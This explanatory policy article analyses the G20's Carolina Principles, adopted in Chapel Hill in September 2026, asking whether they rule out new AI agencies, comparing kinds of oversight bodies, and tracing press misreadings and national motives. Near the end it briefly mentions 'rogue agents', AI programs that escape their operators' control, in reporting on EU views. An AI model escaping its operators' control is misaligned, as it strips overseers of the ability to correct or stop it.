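# The Carolina Principles and the Preference for Existing Regulators over New AI Agencies

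## What happened in Chapel Hill, and what kinds of body can oversee AI?

*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* is a four-page set of policy guidelines that ministers of the G20, a forum of large economies, adopted on 2 September 2026 in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The United States proposed the guidelines, which are not legally binding. Most of the text concerns research funding, testing and the spread of new technologies in general, but a few lines on regulation drew attention. In them, the ministers prefer, "where appropriate", to govern new technologies through existing rules for particular sectors. For artificial intelligence (AI), that means relying on existing regulators, such as those for medicines, banking and aviation. The adopted text does not rule out new AI agencies, although US officials had asked for a pact against them and press reports often described the result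 as one.

### How the G20 works

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Its meetings have included presidents and prime ministers since 2008. Its 21 members are nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union. Together they account for 85 per cent of world output and about two-thirds of the world's population, according to *What Does the G20 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

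The G20 has no headquarters or staff. Each year one member holds the presidency, organises the meetings, sets the priorities and sends the invitations. Sunny K S (2026) points out in *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?* that the group also has no founding charter, so a member the host leaves out has no written rule to appeal to. The United States took over the presidency in December 2025. In *America Welcomes a New G20*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025) then named three themes for the year, including "removing regulatory burdens" and new technologies.

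Most G20 work happens below the level of leaders. At a ministerial meeting, the ministers in charge of one subject, such as finance or health, negotiate a statement on that subject. The leaders' summit closes the year with a joint declaration on all subjects, which the leaders' personal negotiators, called sherpas, spend months drafting. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) describes them working on it in Washington at the end of June. Unless the leaders endorse it, a ministerial text has the backing of only the ministers who agreed to it. The Principles are to go before the leaders in December, according to *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report in The Star.

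The G20 adopts texts by consensus, without a vote, so a text passes only if no delegation in the talks holds out against it. Any delegation can block a sentence, and negotiators usually resolve an objection by softening the wording until the objector can accept it. A delegation may therefore agree to a text without being enthusiastic about it. Consensus can also fail. In the same week as the Chapel Hill meeting, China accepted only part of a statement by G20 finance ministers because it disliked language on trade imbalances and debt, as MLex reported in *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026).

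G20 statements, unlike ratified treaties, are not legally binding. Parliaments do not ratify them and no court enforces them. According to CFR, their implementation depends on each government's political will. The ministers in Chapel Hill acknowledged this in the Principles, which ask for flexible application and call on members to "develop their own policies".

### The meeting of 1 and 2 September

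The US hosts were the Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under its director, Michael Kratsios. The Commerce Department controls exports of chips and models and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, while the White House office has no regulatory powers. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) described the two as rivals for control of the administration's AI policy and pointed to the programme, which gave each a day, as a sign of the split. A White House spokesperson called that account "fake news".

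Kratsios led the first day, Tuesday, at the Carolina Inn. He spoke by video link with Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump on AI, also addressed the ministers by video. Sacks opposed a new regulatory body for AI because, he said, "a thicket of laws" already applies to it. Some ministers presented their own plans. Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, described his government's investment programme for data centres, semiconductors and physical AI.

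Lutnick hosted Wednesday's program and wanted his guests there in person. Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026), published that morning, listed a breakfast conversation with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, followed by interviews with Tom Brown, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, with Sam Altman of OpenAI over lunch, and with Alex Karp of the data company Palantir. After his session, Huang told reporters that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. Before the summit opened, The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) remarked that so many executives made an odd guest list for a meeting of governments.

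At the close Lutnick and Kratsios announced two agreed documents. The longer is the G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement (2026), or Chapel Hill statement for short. It has six parts, which the ministers call pillars:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- AI in public services
- technical skills
- intellectual property
- technical standards
- supply chains

The breadth reflects the attendance of both trade and technology ministers. The trade discussions covered intellectual property, standards and supply chains, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a Chinese financial news item on the meeting.

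The other document is the Carolina Principles, which the first pillar of the statement summarises. Its 24 aims are in three parts that follow a technology through its life, with seven on research, eight on testing and commercialisation, and nine on adoption. None mentions AI by name. The choice between existing and new regulation comes up mainly in the first three aims on adoption. Clause III.1 is about applying existing sector frameworks, III.2 is about aiming new regulation at gaps, and III.3 is about relying on existing law for clarity.

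### Who was in the room

"That means we had all 20 countries agree", Lutnick told the closing press conference, the Indian news agency IANS reported. His count is not exact, because the G20 has 19 member countries and two unions of countries, and the host had excluded one of the 19.

That country is South Africa. Rubio announced in December 2025 that the United States would not invite its government to any G20 meeting during the US presidency, and would invite Poland as a guest. The administration appears to have kept to this all year. Every member except South Africa attended the first sherpa meeting, also in December 2025, according to the attendance list in The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *S'Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting*. South Africa was also absent when foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 30 October, as Sunny K S noted. The US list for the leaders' summit on 14 and 15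 December omits it too, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

South Africa almost certainly took no part in the Chapel Hill meeting, though the evidence is indirect because neither adopted document lists the delegations. Channel Africa's *Minister criticises G20 silence over SA's exclusion from US meetings* reports remarks that Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, made three weeks after the meeting. He complained that other members had kept quiet about his country's exclusion from the US meetings, and said it would not turn up uninvited. Both Chapel Hill texts open in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", a phrase that commits only the people present.

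Without South Africa, 20 of the G20's 21 members remain, which matches Lutnick's figure if he was counting the two unions as countries. IANS gives no breakdown, and he may simply have been using the group's name. Adding Poland brings the total back to 21, the number of countries reported in The Korea Times' *Korea's science minister attends G20 Innovation Ministerial event* (2026), which cites the Korean science ministry for Poland's place as a guest. China sent a vice minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, who met the heads of the US, Brazilian, Italian and Russian delegations. Bloomberg lists both China and Russia among the supporters.

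Lutnick claimed unanimity, but it would be fairer to say that every member the United States invited agreed. Those members are still a wide range of governments. They do not include South Africa, which has not agreed to the Principles in any form.

### Six kinds of oversight body

Governments have at least six options for overseeing AI, not just existing regulators and new agencies, and many use several at once. The most important differences are how much of the economy a body covers and whether it can stop anything.

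**Sectoral regulators**, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), each oversee one field, including the AI used in it. US law generally treats software sold for diagnosing disease as a medical device, and most devices that carry real risk need the FDA's permission before they go on sale. The FDA can also inspect manufacturers and order the recall of a dangerous device.

A **dedicated AI authority** is a body whose main job is to oversee AI across sectors. In 2023, for example, Spain set up the Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence to help enforce the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, national authorities can demand technical documents from a company and order it to correct or withdraw an AI system. They can also impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for practices that the Act bans outright.

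**Coordinating bodies** exist because regulators' responsibilities overlap. In Britain, the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial services use the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to share information, publish joint work and avoid giving companies contradictory instructions. The forum itself cannot impose fines or issue orders, and those powers stay with its members.

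A **testing institute** provides information about AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, with the developers' agreement and often before release. It can report alarming findings to the company and ministers, and it can publish them, but it cannot block a model's release.

A **self-regulatory organisation** is funded by the industry it polices and overseen by a public regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is the one for US stockbrokers. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine brokers or bar them from the business. It can enforce its rules because federal law requires nearly all brokerages that deal with the public to join, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.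 Axios reported that the Trump administration was debating a similar body for AI at the time of the Chapel Hill meeting, so the hosts were advising others on a question they had not yet settled for their own country.

The last kind is the **international body**. The G20 created one in 2009, the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators watch for dangers to the world's financial system and agree on recommendations. Members review one another's progress, but the board cannot compel a country to act. Treaties give some international bodies stronger powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, sends inspectors into nuclear plants.

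Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI tool that reads chest X-rays and marks possible tumours. Each kind of body would oversee the tool differently.

| Body | What it could do about the tool | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Sectoral regulator | Demand proof of accuracy before sale, refuse permission, order a recall | Apply the lessons to AI in hiring or lending, which lie outside its field |
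| Dedicated AI authority | Enforce duties common to all risky AI, such as record-keeping and human oversight, and fine the maker | Judge an acceptable rate of missed tumours without borrowing medical expertise |
| Coordinating body | Help the medical and data protection regulators agree on how the maker may use patients' scans | Settle the matter if they disagree |
| Testing institute | Measure how often the tool errs or how easily someone can fool it, and warn the government | Make the company hand the tool over, or keep a bad one off the market |
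| Self-regulatory organisation | Set standards for its members, audit them, fine or expel the maker | Reach a company that has not joined, unless the law makes membership compulsory |
| International body | Draw up a common test, so that makers need not repeat trials in every country | Approve or ban the tool anywhere, unless a treaty gives it that power |

The divisions between these bodies are less clear in practice. Spain's AI agency might never review the X-ray tool, because the European Union by default leaves medical devices to the authorities that already supervise them. The UK AI Security Institute probably wouldn't review it either, because it works on general models, not hospital software.

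The tool is also an easy case for a sectoral regulator because its maker sells it for diagnosis, and the FDA's authority over software depends largely on its intended use. If a patient shows a photo of the same X-ray to a general chatbot whose maker never offered it as a medical product, the answer may be just as wrong, but it is much less clear that the FDA has any authority.

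## Do the Carolina Principles rule out new AI agencies?

The Carolina Principles do not rule out new AI agencies. The ministers agreed to favour existing rules and to aim new ones at gaps, but neither of the texts on regulation they adopted in Chapel Hill contains any objection to setting up a regulator, even though the longer one, the G20 statement, mentions AI often. The words "agency", "authority" and "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the G20 Principles or their preamble. The Principles mention regulators once, in clause III.3, where the ministers want governments to work closely with regulators and give them flexibility.

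The Principles still matter to a government considering an AI agency. Several clauses would count against an agency that duplicates others' work, though how strongly depends on fairly small choices of wording.

### The five clauses on regulation

In clause III.1, the ministers aim to apply existing "sector-specific regulatory frameworks" to emerging technologies, "where appropriate". A framework here is the law and procedure for one field, such as the rules on medical devices. In the same clause, the ministers explain that these frameworks come with expertise in the field, enforcement tools and an understanding of risks in context. A medical regulator already has all three for the X-ray tool.

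Clause III.1 concerns only the "use" of technologies. A hospital using an X-ray tool and a bank using a credit model each have a regulator. Training a large model is not a use in any particular sector, and the clause offers no guidance on who should supervise it.

III.1 also ends with a phrase about "incorporating lessons learned across technology applications", which is awkward for a country with only sectoral regulators. If a hiring tool fails because its maker trained it on unrepresentative data, the medical regulator ought to hear about it, since an X-ray tool may have the same flaw. A coordinating body like Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum could pass that information on, so a government could reasonably set one up to carry out III.1.

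In Clause III.2, the ministers aim to focus "any new regulation" on novel considerations that existing law "cannot adequately address", and to write rules that fill gaps without duplicating existing protections. The word "any" leaves room for new regulation without calling for it, but "adequately" matters more. Suppose a patient delays treatment because a chatbot misread her X-ray. She may be able to sue the company and win damages three years later. Existing law addresses the harm by giving her a remedy, but a government could still conclude that the remedy comes too late to be adequate. A new rule would then be consistent with III.2.

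The summary of the Principles in the Chapel Hill statement leaves that word out and reserves new regulation for considerations that existing frameworks "cannot address". Under the shorter wording, a poor remedy might count as a remedy, and the patient's case would then no longer show a gap. The full text should carry more weight than the summary, but an opponent of a new AI law could accurately quote the summary against it.

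In clause III.3, the ministers want companies to know which rules apply to them. Governments should rely on existing law "where possible", which is stricter than "where appropriate" because lawyers can often stretch an old law to cover a new product even when that is a bad idea. But where existing frameworks "do not fit neatly", regulators should have the flexibility to choose a suitable pathway (the route a product takes through the rules), and should then keep it stable and predictable. For the chatbot that reads X-rays, a medical regulator might decide to treat it as a device, exempt it, or publish guidance on which answers bring it under device law.

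Clauses III.2 and III.3 refer to existing "legal frameworks" and, unlike III.1, are not limited to particular sectors. Laws on data protection and product liability therefore count. A law written for AI also seems to count if it is already in force, because the ministers set no cut-off date for what is "existing".

Under clause III.5, the ministers aim to update frameworks when new capabilities or operating experience show that requirements are "no longer appropriately calibrated". Such requirements can be too lax as well as too strict, though US officials have talked mostly about removing burdens. For example, a regulator that approves medical software once, then lets the maker replace the underlying model every month without further review, could cite III.5 as a reason to tighten its procedure.

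Under clause III.6, governments should consider the "opportunity cost" of delayed or forgone adoption, which is the benefit people miss while they wait. If the X-ray tool would catch 200 tumours a year that doctors now overlook, an extra year of review means 200 late diagnoses. The regulator has to weigh that against the harm if the tool turns out to be unreliable. The ministers list this factor "among other factors" and give it no particular weight. It applies equally to existing and new regulators. A medical regulator with a two-year queue would do worse on this measure than a new AI agency that decided in three months. But a new agency would also cause delays if companies needed its permission before it had hired anyone to grant it.

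The second part of the Principles, on testing and commercialisation, opens by encouraging regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator relaxes some of its rules for a supervised trial. Under II.4, governments should use what they learn from these trials for the "revision or development" of regulations, so the ministers plainly expected some new regulation. No clause specifies whether an existing body or a new one should supervise the trials.

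### How much the qualifiers take away

Each part of the Principles opens with "We aim to", and that phrase applies to all 24 items, including everything on regulation. The ministers used firmer wording in the Chapel Hill statement of the same day, where they wrote "We will pursue practical measures" about putting AI into public services.

The firmest request in the Principles weighs against reading them as a ban on new agencies. In it, the preamble calls on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies. The ministers also tie flexible application to each country's laws and circumstances. The Chapel Hill statement similarly refers to "sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the Principles, wording that allows a country's policy to depart from them.

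Because of these qualifiers, a critic trying to show that a new AI agency went against III.1 would have to argue that sectoral rules were appropriate for the technology and that nothing in the country's legal system or circumstances justified a different choice. The government that set up the agency judges both points, and the Principles provide no review through which another member could contest its judgement.

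The clauses still express a preference for existing regulators. Lutnick described getting agreement as "an enormous amount of work", which suggests the delegations thought the wording mattered. Even if it applied III.2 flexibly, a government would find it hard to defend creating an AI agency without first checking what its medicines and banking regulators already do.

Both sides can also cite the preamble, where the ministers wrote that governments should draw lessons from "how mature technologies evolved under prior policy frameworks". In the United States, that history includes creating new agencies for new technologies. Congress set up the Federal Radio Commission in 1927, when broadcasters were interfering with one another's signals, and the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, after a series of mid-air collisions. The successors of both are among today's sectoral regulators. A supporter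 of an AI agency could say that AI is now where aviation was then. An opponent could reply that aviation is one industry with one kind of accident to prevent, whereas AI is used in nearly every industry, and most of them already have a regulator. The preamble doesn't settle whether the comparison with aviation holds.

*The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (G20, 2026), a companion document on industry and jobs, comes closer to applying III.1 to AI by name. It links the spread of AI to "sector-specific, risk-based approaches to deployment", this time without "where appropriate". The phrase still concerns approaches rather than agencies. The European Union also calls its AI Act risk-based, because the Act places heavier duties on riskier uses, so "risk-based" also describes a law that the US hosts were criticising.

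### What the US wanted and what the ministers adopted

The belief that the Principles forbid new agencies comes from Rozen's Reuters report, published the morning the meeting opened. Rozen described the US position using two sources, a White House official and an advance copy of Kratsios's speech. The US request differed between the two sources, and the ministers' final wording differs from both.

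| Source of the wording | What it asks of governments | What it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| White House official, as Rozen reported on 1 September | Do not set up new regulatory organisations to oversee AI development | A type of body, whatever rules it enforces |
| Kratsios's prepared remarks, as Rozen reported on 1 September | "reserve new regulation for novel considerations" | New rules, except on novel matters |
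| Clause III.2, as the G20 ministers adopted it on 2 September | "focus any new regulation on novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address | New rules that duplicate existing ones |

The main difference is that the official wanted governments not to create a certain kind of body, while Kratsios's remarks and the adopted clause are about the content of regulation. Whether a government creates such a body doesn't determine what its rules contain.

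Kratsios gave a good example of a new rule without a new body. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), he said commercial drones needed new regulation because the existing aviation rules weren't designed for large-scale drone delivery. Under rules the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted in 2016, a pilot generally has to keep a small drone in sight or obtain a waiver, which is impractical for a company delivering parcels across a city. The FAA, an existing regulator, set about filling this gap with a proposed rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight. It sent the proposal to the White House's regulatory review office in spring 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Progress on Key Drone Rules* (2025).

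The drone example shows how the US hosts pictured gap-filling. When a new problem comes up within a sector, that sector's regulator writes a new rule. The example is less informative about problems that fall outside any sector, because drones fly and so already fell under an aviation regulator.

Governments can also create a body without writing new rules. Rozen and Whittington reported that on the first day in Chapel Hill, Hassabis called on the G20 officials to set up safety tests for AI systems. If a government created a testing institute for that purpose, like the UK AI Security Institute, clause III.2 would hardly apply. The White House official's request might not cover such an institute either, since the official objected to regulatory organisations.

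To "reserve" regulation for novel matters is to have none on other matters, while to "focus" it on them is to put most of the effort there but allow some regulation elsewhere. The adopted clause therefore gives governments a milder instruction than Kratsios's phrase. It also gives them a clearer question to answer, because it specifies that a consideration counts when existing law cannot deal with it adequately.

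The evidence is too weak to treat the three rows as successive drafts that other delegations softened at each step. Kratsios told reporters on Tuesday afternoon that China had already signed, so the wording may have been final, or close to it, when he spoke that morning. "Reserve" may have been his paraphrase. He paraphrased more freely in the speech, telling the ministers, in Rozen and Whittington's account, that countries signing on had agreed to avoid writing "entirely new regulations for AI", which goes further than any clause in the adopted text. Neither Reuters article mentions a draft with a sentence against new agencies, so it is unclear whether the United States ever proposed such a draft to the other delegations or only argued for the idea.

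Another mismatch is that the official was worried about organisations that oversee AI *development*, while III.1 is about governing *use*. III.1 is therefore least relevant to the kind of body the official most clearly wanted to prevent, one that supervises how companies train their most powerful models.

### How the result became a pact against AI watchdogs

Kratsios did not give reporters a copy of the document on Tuesday, so the first day's coverage relied on what US officials said about it. Some later articles corrected the impression this gave, but several prominent ones repeated it.

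Bloomberg's report in The Star says the document calls on G20 nations to apply sector-specific approaches and "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". The part about sector-specific approaches is a fair summary of III.1, though it omits the qualifier. The Principles do not call for avoiding new regulatory bodies, although that was the White House official's aim. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) makes the same claim in its headline. It also attributes to the Principles a focus on demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones, which Huang recommended to governments but the ministers did not adopt. The article later describes members as reluctant to build new institutions before finding out whether existing agencies and laws can cope, which is much closer to what III.1 and III.2 support.

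The strongest version of this claim appeared in Taiwan, where 陳榮祥 (2026), in *美國白宮科技政策辦公室（OSTP）與商務部主導提出的《新興技術卡羅萊納原則》*, wrote that the Principles explicitly oppose dedicated AI regulators. The article explained China's signature partly by how well that clause suits Beijing, which already governs AI through existing departments. The Principles contain no such clause, though the explanation may have some merit. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, also published after the meeting, described the Principles as urging governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. It is wrong about both, since III.2 is about how to write new rules.

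Other outlets stayed closer to the wording. MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, kept "where appropriate" and wrote about rules and requirements without mentioning agencies. IANS reported that the Principles recommend existing sector-specific rules where appropriate and new regulation only for novel considerations. The "only" is slightly too strong, but the report is otherwise accurate for a one-sentence summary. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* also left out agencies, but it reported the Chapel Hill statement's general remark that outdated or inflexible regulation can hold back innovation as a call on countries to refrain from such rules.

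We can only guess how Bloomberg arrived at its phrase. Officials probably kept describing the result in the terms they had used beforehand, and a reporter on a deadline probably had little reason to doubt them. The US side's written comments that day were more careful. In the press release that MeriTalk quotes, Kratsios praised "flexible policy frameworks crafted to promote innovation", which fairly describes what the ministers had agreed to.

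### The best case for a stricter reading

A defender of the Bloomberg version could concede that the Principles contain no ban and still argue that they advise against new agencies. Of the strengths cited in III.1, expertise is something a statute can't have, enforcement tools are of little use without inspectors and lawyers, and an understanding of risks in context comes from people who have handled cases. So the ministers were in effect praising the organisations that have these strengths, such as medicines regulators and banking supervisors. On this view, the distinction between frameworks and agencies looks like a technicality, and a new AI agency would open with little of what III.1 values.

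An agency with powers over AI in every sector would also probably overlap with regulators that already have powers over AI in their own sectors. The maker of the X-ray tool might have to prove its accuracy twice, to two bodies with different forms and standards of evidence, the kind of duplication III.2 warns against. If the two disagreed, the company would lose the predictability that III.3 is meant to provide, and hospitals would wait longer for the tool, a delay that governments should take into account under III.6. An article in The Next Web, otherwise sceptical of the US position, also warned that an institution built now would be designed around a technology that nobody understands well, and would be slow to correct later.

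The Carolina Principles favor existing regulators over new AI agencies. Under the Principles, supporters of a new agency have to explain what it would do that existing regulators cannot, and pointing out that AI is new or important is not enough.

But requiring justification for a new agency is different from advising against one. A legislature can define the agency's remit to avoid overlap with existing regulators, as the European Union did with medical devices. A new agency can also hire experts from existing ones, or enforce only the duties that no sectoral regulator covers. The objection about expertise is much weaker where no experienced regulator exists.

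The defender's remaining argument is that the United States proposed the Principles and was open about what it wanted, so perhaps governments should read the text in light of that intention. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers start from the ordinary meaning of the words in context and turn to the negotiating history mainly to confirm that meaning or resolve an ambiguity. The Principles are not a treaty, but the same approach makes sense for any text that many governments agreed on. They all accepted the wording, and one government's hopes for it do not bind the rest. The ministers could easily have included a sentence against new agencies, but the four-page document they adopted does not contain one.

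At least one party to the consensus, the EU, has carried on as if no such advice existed. On 1 September, the day the meeting opened, the European Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers, according to The Next Web. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Axios in Chapel Hill that week that the contrast between Europe and the United States was not "so like black and white", and that the EU was working on its own framework for testing models before release (*EU tech chief*, 2026). This is only modest evidence of what the text means, because the Commission would have had strong reasons to continue whatever the ministers wrote. It does show that the EU saw no conflict it needed to resolve before agreeing.

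### A test in three questions

Clauses III.1 to III.3, read together with III.5, give a government a usable test for a proposed rule on AI:

1. Does an existing framework fit the technology and its use?
2. If it does not fit, or fits badly, is there a gap that existing law cannot adequately fill, even after an update?
3. Does the new rule cover that gap and nothing more?

A proposal to require proof that hospital X-ray software is accurate before it is sold fails the first question if the country's medical regulator already requires this. If the regulator's accuracy tests are out of date, III.5 supports updating them, and the government does not need a separate AI rule.

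The general chatbot is a harder case because device law may not cover it. The government should then look at its other regulators and laws. The medical regulator might be able to extend its guidance, as III.3 encourages, and consumer law may already forbid misleading claims about what the chatbot can do. If the government decides that this is not enough, because patients rely on the answers and no one has to check them, it has found a gap in the sense of III.2. A duty on chatbot makers to test their products on medical images, and to tell users how often the products misread them, would pass the third question, but extending that duty to every maker of medical AI would fail, since it would again cover the X-ray tool.

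None of the three questions is about who should enforce the new rule. For the chatbot, the reasons in III.1 favour the medical regulator, which at least understands what a missed tumour means for a patient. Those reasons are much less useful for a rule on how companies train and secure their most capable models, because in most countries no regulator covers that subject, and there is no established expertise or set of enforcement tools to draw on. A government that finds such a gap can give the work to an existing body or create a new one, and the Principles do not direct it to choose the existing body.

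## Why did the United States want this, and why did the others agree?

The United States had two reasons to promote the Carolina Principles. Its officials had preferred existing regulators for AI since at least 2020, and most of the companies that would gain from lighter rules abroad are American. The other members' reasons are harder to establish, because few governments explained why they agreed. Their conduct before and after the meeting suggests that agreeing required little of them, and that some had already moved part of the way towards the US position.

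### How the preference took shape in Washington

In November 2020, near the end of Donald Trump's first term, the White House budget office sent federal agencies instructions on regulating AI. *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) told them to consider new regulation only after deciding it was necessary, to avoid holding AI to "an impossibly high standard", and to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. By that measure, an X-ray tool that misses one tumour in twenty may be acceptable if doctors on their own miss one in ten.

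Vought was writing about "narrow" AI, which performs specialised tasks, and a specialised tool usually has an obvious regulator. Chatbots that answer questions on almost anything became popular two years later. When Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration again preferred existing regulators, although the leading products were by then general-purpose models.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 started from the view that slow adoption was holding back AI's benefits. According to the plan's text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), health care was among the slowest sectors to adopt AI, partly because of distrust and complex rules. The plan proposed sandboxes with the help of regulators such as the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also recommended reviewing investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the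 US consumer protection regulator, had begun under President Biden, in case they rested on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". So the administration wanted existing regulators to handle AI, but did not necessarily want them to be strict.

Abroad, Kratsios often put the idea in moderate terms. In December 2025 he told technology ministers from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, that "complete de-regulation" would not deliver AI's full benefits, because people need safeguards before they will trust the technology. Fox News reported that he wanted allies to adopt "smart, sector-specific regulations". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he indicated to a congressional subcommittee in January that the United States might also need such regulation. A month later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026)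 argued that updating existing frameworks would assure companies that future rules would be "common-sense developments of today's".

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress released in March, states the objection to new agencies explicitly, whereas the Carolina Principles do not. In it, the White House advises Congress against setting up a new federal body to write rules for AI, and recommends leaving AI applications in each sector to existing regulators and industry-led standards.

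Even that sentence would allow a testing institute or a coordinating body, since neither makes rules. The White House also wanted national security agencies to have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. But it wanted to stop US states from regulating AI development, and it named no civilian body to regulate it instead.

Several items in the Principles closely resemble these earlier US positions.

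| Item in the Principles | Earlier US position | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandboxes (II.1 and II.3) | Set up sandboxes with the help of existing regulators | AI Action Plan, in AGORA |
| Existing sector frameworks (III.1) | Use existing bodies "with subject matter expertise" | The White House, March 2026 |
| New rules aimed at gaps (III.2) | Consider new rules only once they are necessary | Vought, 2020 |
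| Clarity through existing law (III.3) | Update existing frameworks to give industry certainty | Kratsios, February 2026 |
| Performance-based standards (III.4) | Set performance goals and avoid prescribing technical designs | Vought, 2020 |
| Opportunity cost of delay (III.6) | Weigh the "risks and costs of not implementing the system" | Vought, 2020 |

The resemblance doesn't prove that US officials drafted the Principles from these documents. Many governments already favour performance-based rules and weigh costs against benefits, and Vought himself drew on a 1993 executive order about federal regulation in general. Other delegations probably accepted these ideas more easily because they were familiar.

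### What the United States stood to gain

The US case to other governments was mainly about adoption. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that a lack of trust and regulatory certainty were the two main limits on the use of AI in America. He warned that focusing too much on speculative risks could keep AI from reaching its potential, as he thought had happened with nuclear power.

Kratsios said in the same speech that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States. This helps explain the commercial interest, because a new regulator in Brussels or Brasília may matter as much as one in Washington to companies with so many foreign users.

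He had been more direct about sales the previous summer. Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, offered Asia-Pacific governments a choice between a European model of "fear and overregulation" and a deal with the United States. The deal covered packages of American chips, data storage, models and applications, with US government loans and insurance available. He called the administration "unapologetically America First" but said buyers would benefit too.

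Sectoral regulation suits that export campaign because rules on the use of AI place many of the duties on the hospital or bank that adopts a model. A dedicated AI authority is more likely to place duties on the model's developer, which in most countries would be a foreign company, usually an American one. If 20 such authorities each had to approve a model before its release, the developer would have to wait for the slowest or leave some countries out. Profits could also suffer if government requirements delayed new models or forced changes to them, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026).

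Competition from China made the campaign more urgent, according to Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. He told Reuters that the administration wanted other countries to stay "within the American tech ecosystem" as Chinese open-weight models improved. Governments and companies can download such models and run them on their own computers, without depending on an American cloud service. The Action Plan supports his reading. It said open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

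The Principles are a weak tool against Chinese competition, though. No clause favours American models, and a Brazilian hospital could use a Chinese model and still satisfy its medical regulator. Lighter rules help whichever company has the best or cheapest product. US officials seem to have assumed that this would be an American company, since Kratsios told the Asia-Pacific ministers that America's lead was "significant and undeniable".

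Commercial interest also cannot explain the origin of the preference, which predates the export campaign. Vought asked agencies to make sure that regulation did not disadvantage American companies, but he was writing about US rules, two years before ChatGPT. The export campaign later gave officials a strong reason to promote the preference abroad.

### What the companies asked for

Musk went furthest of the executives in Chapel Hill. Axios reported that when Kratsios asked what foreign governments should do, Musk replied that new things must be "default legal as opposed to default illegal" and complained that in the EU they were generally illegal by default. Under his rule, a company could sell any product that no law forbade, without first asking permission.

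Musk's position is quite different from clause III.1, on relying on existing sector frameworks. Some of the strongest existing regulators, including the FDA, require permission in advance. A government that followed Musk would have to weaken those regulators, which III.1 would normally leave as they are.

Other executives had narrower requests. Zuckerberg asked governments not to restrict open-weight models, which Meta was promoting. Huang wanted regulation limited to practical harm. Hassabis, by contrast, asked for government safety tests, and Altman told Axios that OpenAI had "of course" gone through the administration's voluntary review of its Astra model.

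The executives' presence shows how much access they had, but it is weak evidence that they shaped the text. Kratsios announced China's agreement on the first afternoon, before Huang and Altman had spoken. Companies may well have lobbied earlier, through channels that leave less of a public record.

### The European Union

Virkkunen gave the fullest public account of any member's position. She told Axios that the United States often achieved protections similar to Europe's through court cases, and AFP's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026) reported the same argument. For example, if a chatbot gave an American patient dangerous advice about her medicines, her family might sue, and the company might then change the chatbot for everyone. A European regulator might already have required the company to assess that risk.

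Her comparison is fair up to a point, but the family sues only after someone has been hurt. The comparison is also about which harms worry governments, whereas the Principles are about which laws should cover those harms. Two governments can both worry about medical chatbots and still disagree about whether to have an AI Act.

The EU had been easing its own rules before Chapel Hill. Kroet (2025), in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*, reported that the Commission was preparing "targeted amendments" that would probably lighten the burden on AI companies. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the EU aimed to move faster on AI without weakening its core digital rules. The clauses on clarity and on updating old requirements fit that programme well.

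Virkkunen did not, however, accept the US view of the AI Act. In October she said the Act was adequate for dealing with rogue agents, AI programs that escape their operators' control, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In an interview that month, she predicted that countries now unwilling to regulate AI would soon return to the question, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для ШІ* (2026).

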